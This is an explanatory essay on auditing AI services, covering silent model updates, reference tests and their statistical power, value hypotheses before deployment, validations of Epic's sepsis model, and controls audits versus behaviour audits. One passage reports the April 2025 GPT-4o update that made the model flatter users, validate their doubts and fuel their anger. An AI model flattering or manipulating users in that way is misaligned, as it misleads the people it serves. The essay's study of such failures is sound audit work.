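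An audit result may become outdated even when a model name is supposed to refer to a fixed version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model's answers changed between June and August, and that the model began refusing two veterinary questions. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. Both could be true if something outside the model changed, such as a separate safety filter.

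The largest reversal is in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas. In mid-August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In early October, the service with the same name showed about ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. The August results came from an earlier project, so the testing may have differed slightly, but GPT-4o's results were similar in both months.

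Buying through a reseller also carries the risk of getting a different model from the one advertised. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's official service but only about 37% through the resellers. The paper adds that passing such a check once does not show that the reseller will keep supplying the same model.

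### Learning or malfunction

An auditor can learn from these tests that something has changed, but seldom what. With the test from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, for instance, an auditor cannot tell a new model from new hardware. This problem underlies Hiromu Kitamura's point in January 2023 that auditors must be able to tell learning from malfunction. According to JDLA's report of the session, much work remained before anyone could do this systematically.

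Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the worse answers Claude gave in August and September 2025 entirely to three faults in the company's servers and software, rather than to retraining. One fault sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, and after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

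An outside auditor would have struggled to find the fault too. At a rate of 0.8%, only about eight of 1,000 test cases would have gone to the wrong server. The system also tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so the auditor could have missed the fault entirely or run into it repeatedly.

OpenAI had the opposite experience that April, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the training ran as planned and drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

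OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It rewrote the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. An auditor who tested ChatGPT repeatedly that week could have examined the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different prompt, all under the name GPT-4o.

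Kitamura's two categories therefore overlap. Learning is one way a model's parameters can change, whereas malfunction means the service is not doing what its provider intended. The GPT-4o update was learning, and it also produced behaviour that OpenAI's published principles discourage. An auditor has to establish both whether the parameters changed and whether the provider wanted the result.

Even a large change in an audit result is hard to explain without the right records. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that measured GPT-4o's influence when it evaluates other AI agents. The influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, under the same dated model name. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. But the exact zeros might also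 come from a fault elsewhere, perhaps in how the software read the answers, and nobody can check this without a copy of the May version.

### Evidence that would separate them

A stored copy of the old model is the most useful evidence. Suppose the auditor wants to know why the applicant with 63 points now has 68. The auditor restores January's model and runs it on the current servers with the current prompts. If it also gives 68, retraining did not cause the change, and the auditor should look at the prompts, filters, software and hardware. If it gives 63, the new parameters are responsible. (If the output varies at random, the auditor needs many runs of each version.)

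A provider that rents its LLM usually cannot keep a copy of the old version, and the supplier may withdraw it. This happened during the research for *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of LLMs that mark essays, when the supplier restricted access to an older Claude model. The researchers noticed within hours because they kept sending the same few prompts at temperature zero. A screening provider can at least run the same check and save the answers.

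If the parameters changed, the auditor needs the data lineage, a record of where the training data came from and what staff did to it. For example, if the provider added data from a hospital group and the applicant is a nurse, a higher score is a plausible result of learning. But the lineage might show that a script swapped "hired" and "rejected" in one customer's records. The model would have learned from those records too, and nobody could tell from the model file that the labels were wrong.

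The provider also needs a fixed reference test, a set of cases that it runs on every version. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for comparing two versions, the probability that they reach a different outcome on a request:

D = Pr[*g*(old, *x*) ≠ *g*(new, *x*)]

Here *x* is an application, and *g* is the outcome, such as shortlist or reject. If the value is above zero, an auditor should read the cases whose outcomes changed. A changed outcome is not in itself a failure, because the new one may be better. The measure misses changes that leave the outcome the same, such as a score that rises from 66 to 90 when the cutoff is 65.

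Scores need their own comparison because a new model may give the same input a higher score. *LLM Judges as Raters* examined five version updates, and all five changed how severely the model marked. The direction and size of the change varied even among models from the same supplier. In the screening service, such an update would let more or fewer people past the cutoff even though the cutoff itself had not changed.

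The auditor should first compare a version with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. The average difference should be zero, and the variation between runs shows how much apparent change is noise.

Kaplan also found that a reference test can miss a change if it uses only one setting. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. If the screening provider switches off reasoning after an audit to save money, a fault that was already present during the audit may appear for the first time.

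None of this establishes what the provider intended. To show that, staff have to write down before retraining what changes they expect. They might predict that scores for nurses will rise by three to six points and that other scores will move by less than one point. If scores for accountants then fall by eight points, the provider cannot easily describe this as learning. The auditor can check the date of the prediction just as a payroll auditor checks the date of an approval.

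### How small a fall a test can detect

Suppose the reference test has 1,000 pairs of résumés, each with one clearly better-qualified applicant. (All figures are invented.) January's model ranks 920 pairs correctly, or 92%. A different 1,000 pairs would have given a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), or about 0.86 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 1.7 points either way.

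Retraining then lowers the model's true accuracy to 90%. The auditor, unaware of this, tests the new version on a fresh sample of 1,000 pairs. Both results contain sampling error, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 1,000), or about 1.28 points. At the usual 5% significance level, the auditor can report a change only if the measured gap is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points. The true gap is only 2 points, so the auditor will detect the fall only about one time in three.

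For an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor needs this many pairs for each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

*evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, also warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand cases is often within statistical noise. An auditor who tests 1,000 fresh pairs and reports "no significant change" therefore gives the employer very little reassurance.

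An auditor who runs the same pairs on both versions needs fewer pairs than one who uses fresh pairs for the new version. Reusing the pairs rules out the possibility that accuracy fell because the new pairs were harder, and it lets the auditor concentrate on the results that changed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the new version gets 40 wrong that the old one got right, and 20 right that the old one got wrong, so the total correct falls from 920 to 900. If the two versions were equally accurate, the 60 changes should split roughly 30 to 30, and a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur by chance a little more than once in 100 audits. If results change at this rate, about 1,200 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question in this way.

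The saving depends on most results staying the same. If the two versions made unrelated mistakes, about 164 results would change, and reusing the pairs would be no better than drawing new ones. A completely new LLM may come closer to this than a lightly retrained one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of several open models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. Such losses can occur even when the new version is better on average.

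A provider can also tune its model, deliberately or not, until it passes a fixed test. If the applicants change, the old test pairs no longer represent them. *RADE* therefore recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of pairs and a fresh one.

The total can also hide a loss for one group. Suppose a different retraining produced these results on the same 1,000 pairs:

| Applicants in the pair | Pairs | January's model | New model |
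|---|---|---|---|
| Educated in the employer's country | 800 | 736 correct (92%) | 760 correct (95%) |
| Educated abroad | 200 | 184 correct (92%) | 170 correct (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 920 correct (92%) | 930 correct (93%) |

Overall accuracy rises by one point, while accuracy for people educated abroad falls by seven. The overall score hides this loss because the larger group makes up four-fifths of the test. Kaplan had a similar result, where a single overall score would have missed a change concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. Separate results for each group reveal such losses reliably only if the groups are large enough. With 200 fresh pairs per version, an auditor would detect a two-point fall in one group only about one time in ten.

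### Ordinary software changes too

Auditors can apply much of ordinary change control to scheduled retraining if the provider stores each version, tests it and records who approved it. They have dealt with software updates for decades, and payroll customers do not throw away the previous audit report when the vendor releases its yearly update. Drift also has a counterpart in payroll, because an unchanged program starts paying people incorrectly when the law on overtime changes. But the provider of an AI service gets no public notice, as it would with a new law, when applicants begin to write differently.

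The more important difference is how much the auditor has to retest. When the payroll programmer lowered the overtime threshold from 40 hours to 38, the auditor could compare the two versions of the code, see that the holiday pay rule had not changed, and test only overtime. Retraining can change parameters throughout a model, and nobody can tell from those changes which applicants will be affected. For example, after Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, they detected a difference in how it continued paragraphs from Wikipedia.

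A new model may also fail for reasons unrelated to its judgment. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual trial, found that some Claude versions wrote in the wrong programming language or wrapped the requested data in an extra layer. If an update caused such a problem in the screening service, the surrounding software might be unable to read a sensible score. In the same trial, code from one model passed every test one day and failed a test the next. *Test Before You Deploy* interprets this as a sign of a silent change, but a single failure could equally be ordinary randomness.

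The PCAOB's benchmarking rule lets an auditor rely on last year's test of an automated control that hasn't changed. It would therefore suit the screening service's cutoff but not the scores of a retrained model. The auditor needs to rerun the whole reference test for each new version. Doing so by hand would be expensive for a provider that retrains every month, which is one reason people are interested in continuous auditing and in approving some kinds of change in advance.

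## Checking the hypothesis about AI's value before the system is inspected

Retesting every new version of the screening service wastes money if the service does nothing useful for the employer. Takashi Akoshima, who spoke on internal audit at the 2020 session in Japan, wanted auditors to start while a company is still deciding whether to use AI. According to the Japan Deep Learning Association, there were no clear standards for internal audits of AI, so he built his own method from system audit standards, experts' papers and his research at ISACA. The method has no official status.

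### Akoshima's sequence

Akoshima adds work at the start and end of a conventional system audit. Before anyone writes requirements, the company forms a hypothesis about what AI would be worth to it and tests that hypothesis. Around the time of release and during operation, staff analyse how well the model has learned. This extra work is hard to judge on a single date, so Akoshima wants auditors to monitor it over time.

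He calls the monitoring before development "Audit by Design". The audit department works closely with the business and management divisions and raises problems early enough for them to act. Once the company has a hypothesis, the auditor checks that staff have clearly stated its purpose, the result they want and how they will test it. Later, the auditor checks that they completed the test. The audit mainly covers the business unit that wants the AI, which for the screening service is the human resources department, but it also covers the division responsible for business administration.

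If the company goes ahead, the auditor inspects the system much as in the payroll audit. The audit now mainly covers the systems department, or the provider if the company buys the service.

Follow-up begins around release. The auditor confirms that staff analysed the state of the model's learning at that point, and that they have and follow a procedure for tracking it afterwards. Participants in the session also wanted auditors to look for overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases.

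For this follow-up, the auditor returns to the business department. Engineers do the retraining, but recruiters are in a better position to notice that the service has started sending them unsuitable people. Vendors also find it hard to judge whether training data and labels are right, because that takes knowledge of the business.

Participants said that when an AI service's risk is low, management accepts it and the internal auditors do not examine the service. This saves money, but it is safe only if the risk is rated honestly. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), which covered 70 government organisations, concluded that these organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Internal auditors should therefore at least check the rating before deciding not to examine a service.

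Akoshima also listed seven areas to examine, though not all of them matter at every stage. The questions about the screening service are invented.

| Area | What it includes | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Policies, management approval, responsibilities, and the line between parts that people can and cannot inspect | Who in human resources answers for a wrong rejection? |
| Development and change management | Plans, cost-effectiveness, conditions of use, testing and acceptance by users | Did recruiters try the service before the employer accepted it? |
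| Data management | Reliable and sufficient input, a suitable model, and checking and correction of output | Can a recruiter correct a score based on a misread application? |
| Operation management | Maintenance, availability, continuity plans and disposal of data | How do recruiters work if the service is down for a week? |
| User support | Explanations, information and help in deciding whether to use AI | Do recruiters know which kinds of applicant the service judges badly? |
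| Security measures | Harm to people or property, ethics, human control, confidentiality, privacy and intellectual property | Who can listen to the interview recordings? |
| Collaboration between AI systems | Risks that arise when systems connect | Does a chatbot's summary of the interview affect the score? |

Akoshima's talk concentrated on the value of using AI and the model's learning, but value appears in this list only as cost-effectiveness, one of several items under development and change management. An auditor who worked through the areas one by one could spend weeks with the systems department and hardly ask whether the employer needed the service.

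### What a value hypothesis contains

A value hypothesis is a testable statement of what using AI will improve, by how much, and what losses are acceptable in return. Suppose the employer writes: "Using the screening service will cut recruiters' screening time by at least 20% without lowering the interview pass rate by more than two percentage points." The interview pass rate is the share of interviewed applicants whom the interviewers approve. A pilot could disprove this hypothesis, unlike a vague claim such as "AI will modernise our recruitment".

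A requirement is something the system must do. For example, the employer may require a score for every application within ten seconds. The service could meet that requirement and still save no time if recruiters do not trust the scores and read every application anyway.

A business case is the whole argument for spending the money, including the licence fee, the cost of training recruiters, the expected number of vacancies and perhaps a wish to keep up with competitors. The value hypothesis is the part that the employer can test before committing itself. Confirming it may not be enough to keep a system running. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 141 AI systems that government organisations had stopped using. The organisations said that 82 of these had performed as well as expected or better. One reason they gave for stopping such systems was a lack of capacity for further development.

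A model metric describes the model's output. If a provider truthfully reports that its model picks the better of two résumés 92% of the time, the employer still does not know how recruiters will use the scores, or whether recruiters were already right 92% of the time without the service.

Akoshima's auditor does not decide whether screening applicants with AI is a good idea. When the company considers the value of AI, the auditor looks at whether the right people discussed it, for instance at a board meeting. When the company tests its hypothesis, the auditor reads the plan and the results and checks them against these questions:

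- Did staff write down the purpose and the result they wanted?
- Did they choose a method that could answer the question?
- Did they set a numerical threshold before they saw any results?
- Did they complete the test and compare its result with the threshold?

The association's report of the session allows non-numerical criteria as well as numerical ones. But numerical ones are easier to audit, because the auditor can check a two-point threshold against the result without knowing anything about recruitment.

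Staff may also complete a test and ignore the result. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a facial recognition programme at New York's transport authority that continued after its pilot, despite a reported error rate of 100%. An auditor should therefore also ask who saw the result and what they decided.

### A pilot that saves time but leaves the question open

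Suppose the employer runs a pilot that randomly splits incoming applications into two groups. (All figures are invented.) Recruiters screen one group with the service and the other without it, until 400 applicants from each group have gone to interview. The interviewers do not know which group an applicant came from.

Recruiters spend 500 hours on screening without the service and 380 hours with it, including time spent checking its recommendations. This 24% saving satisfies the first half of the hypothesis. Of the applicants chosen without the service, 200 (50%) pass the interview, compared with 188 (47%) of those chosen with it.

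The pass rate is three points lower, which is worse than the limit of two points, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 400 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the service's effect on the pass rate runs from about −10 to +4 points. An interval entirely above −2 would confirm the hypothesis, and one entirely below −2 would refute it. This interval includes −2, so the hypothesis is unverified, even though the service saved time.

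A salesperson could describe the same result as "no significant difference in quality", which is no more reassuring here than it was in the small retraining test. If the pass rate fell ten points, from 50% to 40%, the employer would have to interview 250 people instead of 200 to find 100 who pass. The extra interviews could use up the time that recruiters saved.

The auditor could have predicted this problem from the plan. With 400 applicants per arm, the interval extends about seven points either way, so the employer could confirm the hypothesis only if the service appeared to raise the pass rate by about five points. If the service actually made no difference, this would happen about one time in 12. For an 80% chance of success in that case, each arm would need:

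*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.02² = 9,800 applicants

Few employers interview nearly 20,000 people for a pilot. The employer could instead allow a loss of five points, which would require about 1,570 applicants per arm, but it would have to justify a loss of that size. It could also have recruiters and the service screen the same applications separately, then interview everyone either of them chose. The comparison would then depend only on the applicants they disagreed about, which would make a difference easier to detect, just as running the same résumé pairs on two versions of a model does.

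Management may also decide to go ahead with the service while the hypothesis is unverified, because the time saved is valuable and the service can be dropped later. The auditor would then report that the test did not confirm the hypothesis, name who accepted the risk, and check during follow-up whether anyone is still measuring the pass rate. If the project's final report described the pilot as a success, that would be a more serious finding.

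Even a much larger pilot of this kind would leave out the good applicants the service rejected. An auditor who judges only the process can point out that the hypothesis does not cover them, and management can then add a measure, such as interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants.

### Why checking that AI works comes first

The Netherlands Court of Audit found that for 35% of the AI systems in use, nobody knew whether they met expectations. According to NL Times (2024), this was 42 of 120 systems, and most of the others performed as well as expected or better. The Court of Audit says one reason may be that organisations did not set goals in advance. An auditor who arrives years later can do little about this, because staff who already know the results cannot set an unbiased threshold for success.

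Raji and colleagues argue more broadly that people should check whether an AI product works before discussing whether it is fair, explainable or too powerful, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harm. They say that policymakers, scholars and journalists who worry about AI often assume that it works.

Auditors of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule, under which the selection rate for any protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. They rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product. A service that shortlisted people by lottery would be worthless, but it would normally satisfy the four-fifths rule in a large enough sample.

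Raji and colleagues took 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 out of a public collection of more than 800 incidents, and sorted the failures into four groups:

- **Impossible tasks**, such as inferring criminality from a face.
- **Engineering failures**, such as training on bad data.
- **Failures after deployment**, when conditions or users differ from what the developers expected.
- **Communication failures**, such as exaggerated claims by a vendor.

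An early check is most useful for catching impossible tasks and exaggerated claims. For example, if the provider of the screening service claimed to measure honesty from facial expressions in interview recordings, the auditor could ask for evidence of that link before the employer paid for any development. Follow-up checks deal with failures after deployment.

Raji and colleagues started from reported failures, so their collection cannot be used to estimate how often AI fails. It also predates ChatGPT, and current models can do many things that the products they collected could not. Their argument is still sound for a particular purchase, because even a very capable model saves no time if recruiters repeat all its work. But the argument works best for products that plainly fail. If a product is better than guessing but may not be worth its cost, "does it work?" is too simple a question.

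### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals faced this harder question with a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs. Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

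The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. The Epic model had an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

At the alert threshold in the study, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

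Doctors had already recognised many of these cases. Of the patients the model correctly flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged, correctly or not. This figure comes closer to measuring the model's value than the AUC does, because an alert can help only if doctors learn something new from it.

Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis differently, so Epic had not simply miscalculated. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes and counted sepsis as beginning when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had noticed, at the time they noticed it. The Michigan team used a definition closer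 to those of the US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would also have missed more patients with sepsis. A hospital could have written down beforehand whom the alerts were for, how many false alarms those people could handle and how many missed cases it would accept. It could then have tested the model against those criteria instead of comparing Epic's AUC with Michigan's.

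A follow-up study, described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the original Epic model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records, so the findings about the original are now partly out of date.

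Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the original at every site. But when the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and the threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

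Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new version of the sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it on 198,494 visits and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used.

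The method of analysis can matter even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used 31,951 hospital stays to evaluate a version of the model that had not been trained locally. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what clinicians experience, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that required an AUC above 0.80 could have passed or failed the same model on the same patients, depending on the method. The hypothesis therefore has to specify the outcome and the method of analysis as well as the threshold.

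The model's accuracy has improved a great deal since 2021, but the hypothesis that matters most to patients, that its alerts save lives, remains unverified. A silent test cannot verify it, because nobody acts on the scores. Dutta and colleagues cite only one study of the model that suggests better outcomes, where the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. They consider the study prone to bias, partly because closer attention to sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases.

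### Arguments against an early check

Managers may object that deciding whether AI is worth the money is their job. Akoshima answers that the auditor judges the process and leaves the decision to managers. The Global Internal Audit Standards of 2024, extracts of which appear in *Standards Update*, also give internal auditors a broader role than finding faults. They define internal auditing as assurance and advice "designed to add value and improve an organization's operations".

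In practice, the line between process and decision is less clear. Participants in the 2020 session expected internal auditors to confirm whether the business generates value, which external auditors generally do not do. The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives considers it important to ask whether a company needed to develop the AI at all. An auditor who reports that a pilot of 400 applicants per arm is too small is in effect also advising management to wait. Managers can reasonably accept this as long as they remain free to disagree in writing.

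The risk to independence is harder to dismiss. An auditor who helps human resources design the pilot can hardly judge it impartially a year later. The Institute for Future Initiatives suggests that internal auditors work with the department from the planning phase, partly to improve the service, but this is in tension with its requirement that auditors have no conflict of interest with the department they audit.

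The Chartered IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, requires them to avoid or mitigate anything that impairs their objectivity. An auditor can, for example, point out that a hypothesis has no threshold without choosing one. The audit department can also keep a record of the advice it gave and assign a different person to the follow-up. These measures protect the audit from the most obvious conflicts, though a small company may have only one auditor who understands AI. However, if the auditor waits until the service is finished, the company may be unable to repair a fault such as poorly collected training data.

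Staff can also choose a threshold that they know the service will meet, and dating the document does not prevent this. For example, human resources might allow the pass rate to fall by 12 points, and the pilot would then confirm the hypothesis. The auditor can ask for the reasoning behind the threshold, compare it with the current pass rate, and check that whoever set it does not earn a bonus from the project. Requiring staff to report every analysis they ran also helps, since the sepsis studies show how much the choice of analysis can change the result.

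An auditor who judges only the process still cannot reject a well-documented but foolish threshold. At most, the auditor can make sure that the people who approve it understand what it permits. For example, the auditor could tell the board that at a pass rate of 38%, the employer would need 263 interviews rather than 200 to find 100 suitable people.

An employer that gives all its staff a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose to test, because one person drafts letters with it and another summarises contracts. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) explains that researchers have trouble designing representative tests for general-purpose AI, which makes it hard to state definitely what a system can do. Some problems may appear only in realistic use.

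The employer can still write a hypothesis for each important use of the chatbot. If recruiters begin to rank applicants with it, that use needs the same kind of hypothesis and pilot as the screening service, even though the company bought the chatbot for something else. Some problems appear only in realistic use, which is another reason to run a pilot instead of relying on the supplier's general test results. For drafting letters, a rough check of whether staff save time is probably enough. But the employer has to know how staff use the chatbot, and they may start ranking applicants with it without telling anyone.

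## Auditing the provider's controls or the service's behaviour

An employer that has decided the screening service is worth paying for may still want an outsider to check it. An auditor can examine how the provider runs the service, including who approves new versions and how staff label the training data. The auditor can also submit applications to the service and study the results. The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives treats these as two categories of audit, which an auditor may combine. It warns that the audit's findings will disappoint someone unless the parties agree in advance what the auditor will examine.

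### What each audit needs

The Institute for Future Initiatives expects a hiring service to have controls in three places. Management sets a policy on AI and trains staff. The human resources department defines what counts as a correct label, has several people check the labels, and makes decisions by hand when the service cannot. The systems department approves test plans and results, and may release only versions that exceed an accuracy threshold. To audit these controls, the auditor interviews the people responsible and inspects their records, much as in the payroll audit.

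To audit behaviour, the auditor needs a known version of the service, a set of applications and a measure chosen beforehand. The Institute also includes the equipment that records interviews in the audit. An auditor who submits only clean transcripts would miss that a cheap microphone lowers an applicant's score.

The sample conclusions in this table are invented.

| | Provider's controls | Service's behaviour |
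|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Approvals, test records, access lists and interviews with staff | Results from a known version on a described set of applications |
| Sentence the auditor can sign | "In our opinion, the provider's controls over releases were suitably designed and operated effectively during 2026." | "Version 5.3 shortlisted 40% of the men and 28% of the women in the test set." |
| What makes it out of date | Staff stop following the procedure, or the procedure no longer suits the service | The model, the prompts or the applicants change |

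In OneTrust's *2025 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025), the auditor examined whether the privacy software company's controls were "suitably designed and operated effectively" to meet its service commitments and system requirements. The auditor therefore judged the controls against what the company had promised. The management of ANS (2025), a British IT company, makes a similar claim about its own controls, on the condition that certain controls at its suppliers and customers also worked.

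The Compact article on auditing black-box models recommends that auditors separate procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as testing outputs, from those that support limited assurance, such as reviewing controls. This pairing is misleading, because OneTrust's auditor sought reasonable assurance about controls. The level of assurance depends on how much work the auditor did, whether they examined controls or outputs. An employer who sees "reasonable assurance" on a controls report should not take it to mean high confidence in the scores.

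### What audit firms will vouch for

Tomoharu Hase predicted in the 2020 session that audit firms would very probably give assurance on the controls around AI. But he thought they would find it difficult to assure anyone that an AI will not discriminate or cause an accident, according to the Japan Deep Learning Association.

If an auditor tests 3,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no serious error, they can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. A service that handles 200,000 applications a year could still make up to 200 serious errors.

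Auditors also have to think about lawsuits. The Institute for Future Initiatives imagines an auditor who gives a clean opinion on the safety of a self-driving car's AI, and the car then causes an accident. If auditors bore too much of the liability, very few would accept such work, so the Institute suggests considering exemptions or insurance.

An auditor can, however, report on behaviour without promising anything about the future. The statement that version 5.3 shortlisted 40% of men and 28% of women describes a completed test, and another auditor can check it. Hase's prediction is convincing for guarantees, but it is no reason to leave out measurements.

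### Why auditors might prefer one or the other

The best reason to audit controls is that they can outlast a model. If the provider retrains every month, a test of March's model is six releases out of date by September, but the same approval procedure may have applied to all six releases. An audit of controls can also uncover problems that test applications could not, such as an engineer being able to change the prompt without permission.

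Controls can also become less effective over time. The auditor of METR, which evaluates AI models, warns in the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) that people make mistakes and get around controls, and that conclusions may not hold in future if conditions change or staff follow procedures less carefully.

The case for testing a service's behaviour is that its behaviour is what affects people. A job applicant gets an interview because of the service's score, whether or not the provider has kept good approval records. Tests can also reveal faults that nobody thought to write a control for.

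### Twenty-five approvals and a ratio of 0.70

Suppose the provider makes 300 releases in a year, counting new models, prompts and cutoffs. Its rules require a manager to approve signed test results before each release. The auditor samples 25 releases and finds that the right person approved all 25 in time.

This sample could have missed failures. If 30 of the 300 releases had lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would have included none of them about 6% of the time. But assume that the manager did approve every release, so the auditor's favourable opinion on the controls is correct.

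During the same year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for one type of job. The service shortlists 400 of the men (40%) and 280 of the women (28%). The ratio of the two rates is:

0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70

The gap of 12 percentage points is almost six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio also fails the four-fifths rule. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), such a result generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a group.

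The manager had approved tests of accuracy, speed and security, but no control required anyone to compare results for men and women, and nobody did. The auditor's opinion that the controls "operated effectively" is correct, but a human resources director who reads it may reasonably, and wrongly, assume that somebody checked for sex discrimination.

Whether the auditor should have criticised the design of the controls depends on what the provider promised. If its contracts promise only security, availability and approved releases, the controls may suit those commitments. If the provider had also promised to keep the selection ratio above 0.80, the missing comparison would have been a design fault that the auditor had to consider. An employer can therefore make a controls report more useful by getting the provider to promise something specific about fairness before the audit begins.

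A 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to have its privacy practices assessed every two years. The accounting firm PwC reported that the company's privacy controls had operated "with sufficient effectiveness" for the two years to February 2017. EPIC (2018), an American privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment, pointed out that PwC prepared it after Cambridge Analytica had harvested the personal data of 87 million users.

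Facebook had known about the harvesting of user data since 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. PwC based its opinion on the privacy programme that Facebook's management had described. Whether or not PwC should have found the problem, a Facebook user could not learn from that opinion whether anyone had taken their data.

### What readers expect

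The expectation gap is auditors' term for the difference between what readers expect of an audit and what it can establish. The Institute for Future Initiatives gives the example of people who expect an audit to confirm that a hiring service has eliminated all bias. An auditor might confirm only that the service's results meet fairness criteria that the auditor and management defined. The gap grows if the service is too difficult to audit and the auditor can give assurance only on the provider's controls.

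Controls reports already cover some hiring software. Workday, an American maker of human resources software, includes HiredScore AI for Recruiting in the scope of its SOC 2 reports. Meanwhile, job applicants are suing Workday, alleging that its AI hiring features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability.

Workday replies that it made none of the hiring decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court has not decided whether the allegations are true, and will hear arguments in March 2027 about whether the applicants can sue as a group. A favourable SOC 2 report would not settle the dispute, since fairness is not one of the five SOC 2 categories.

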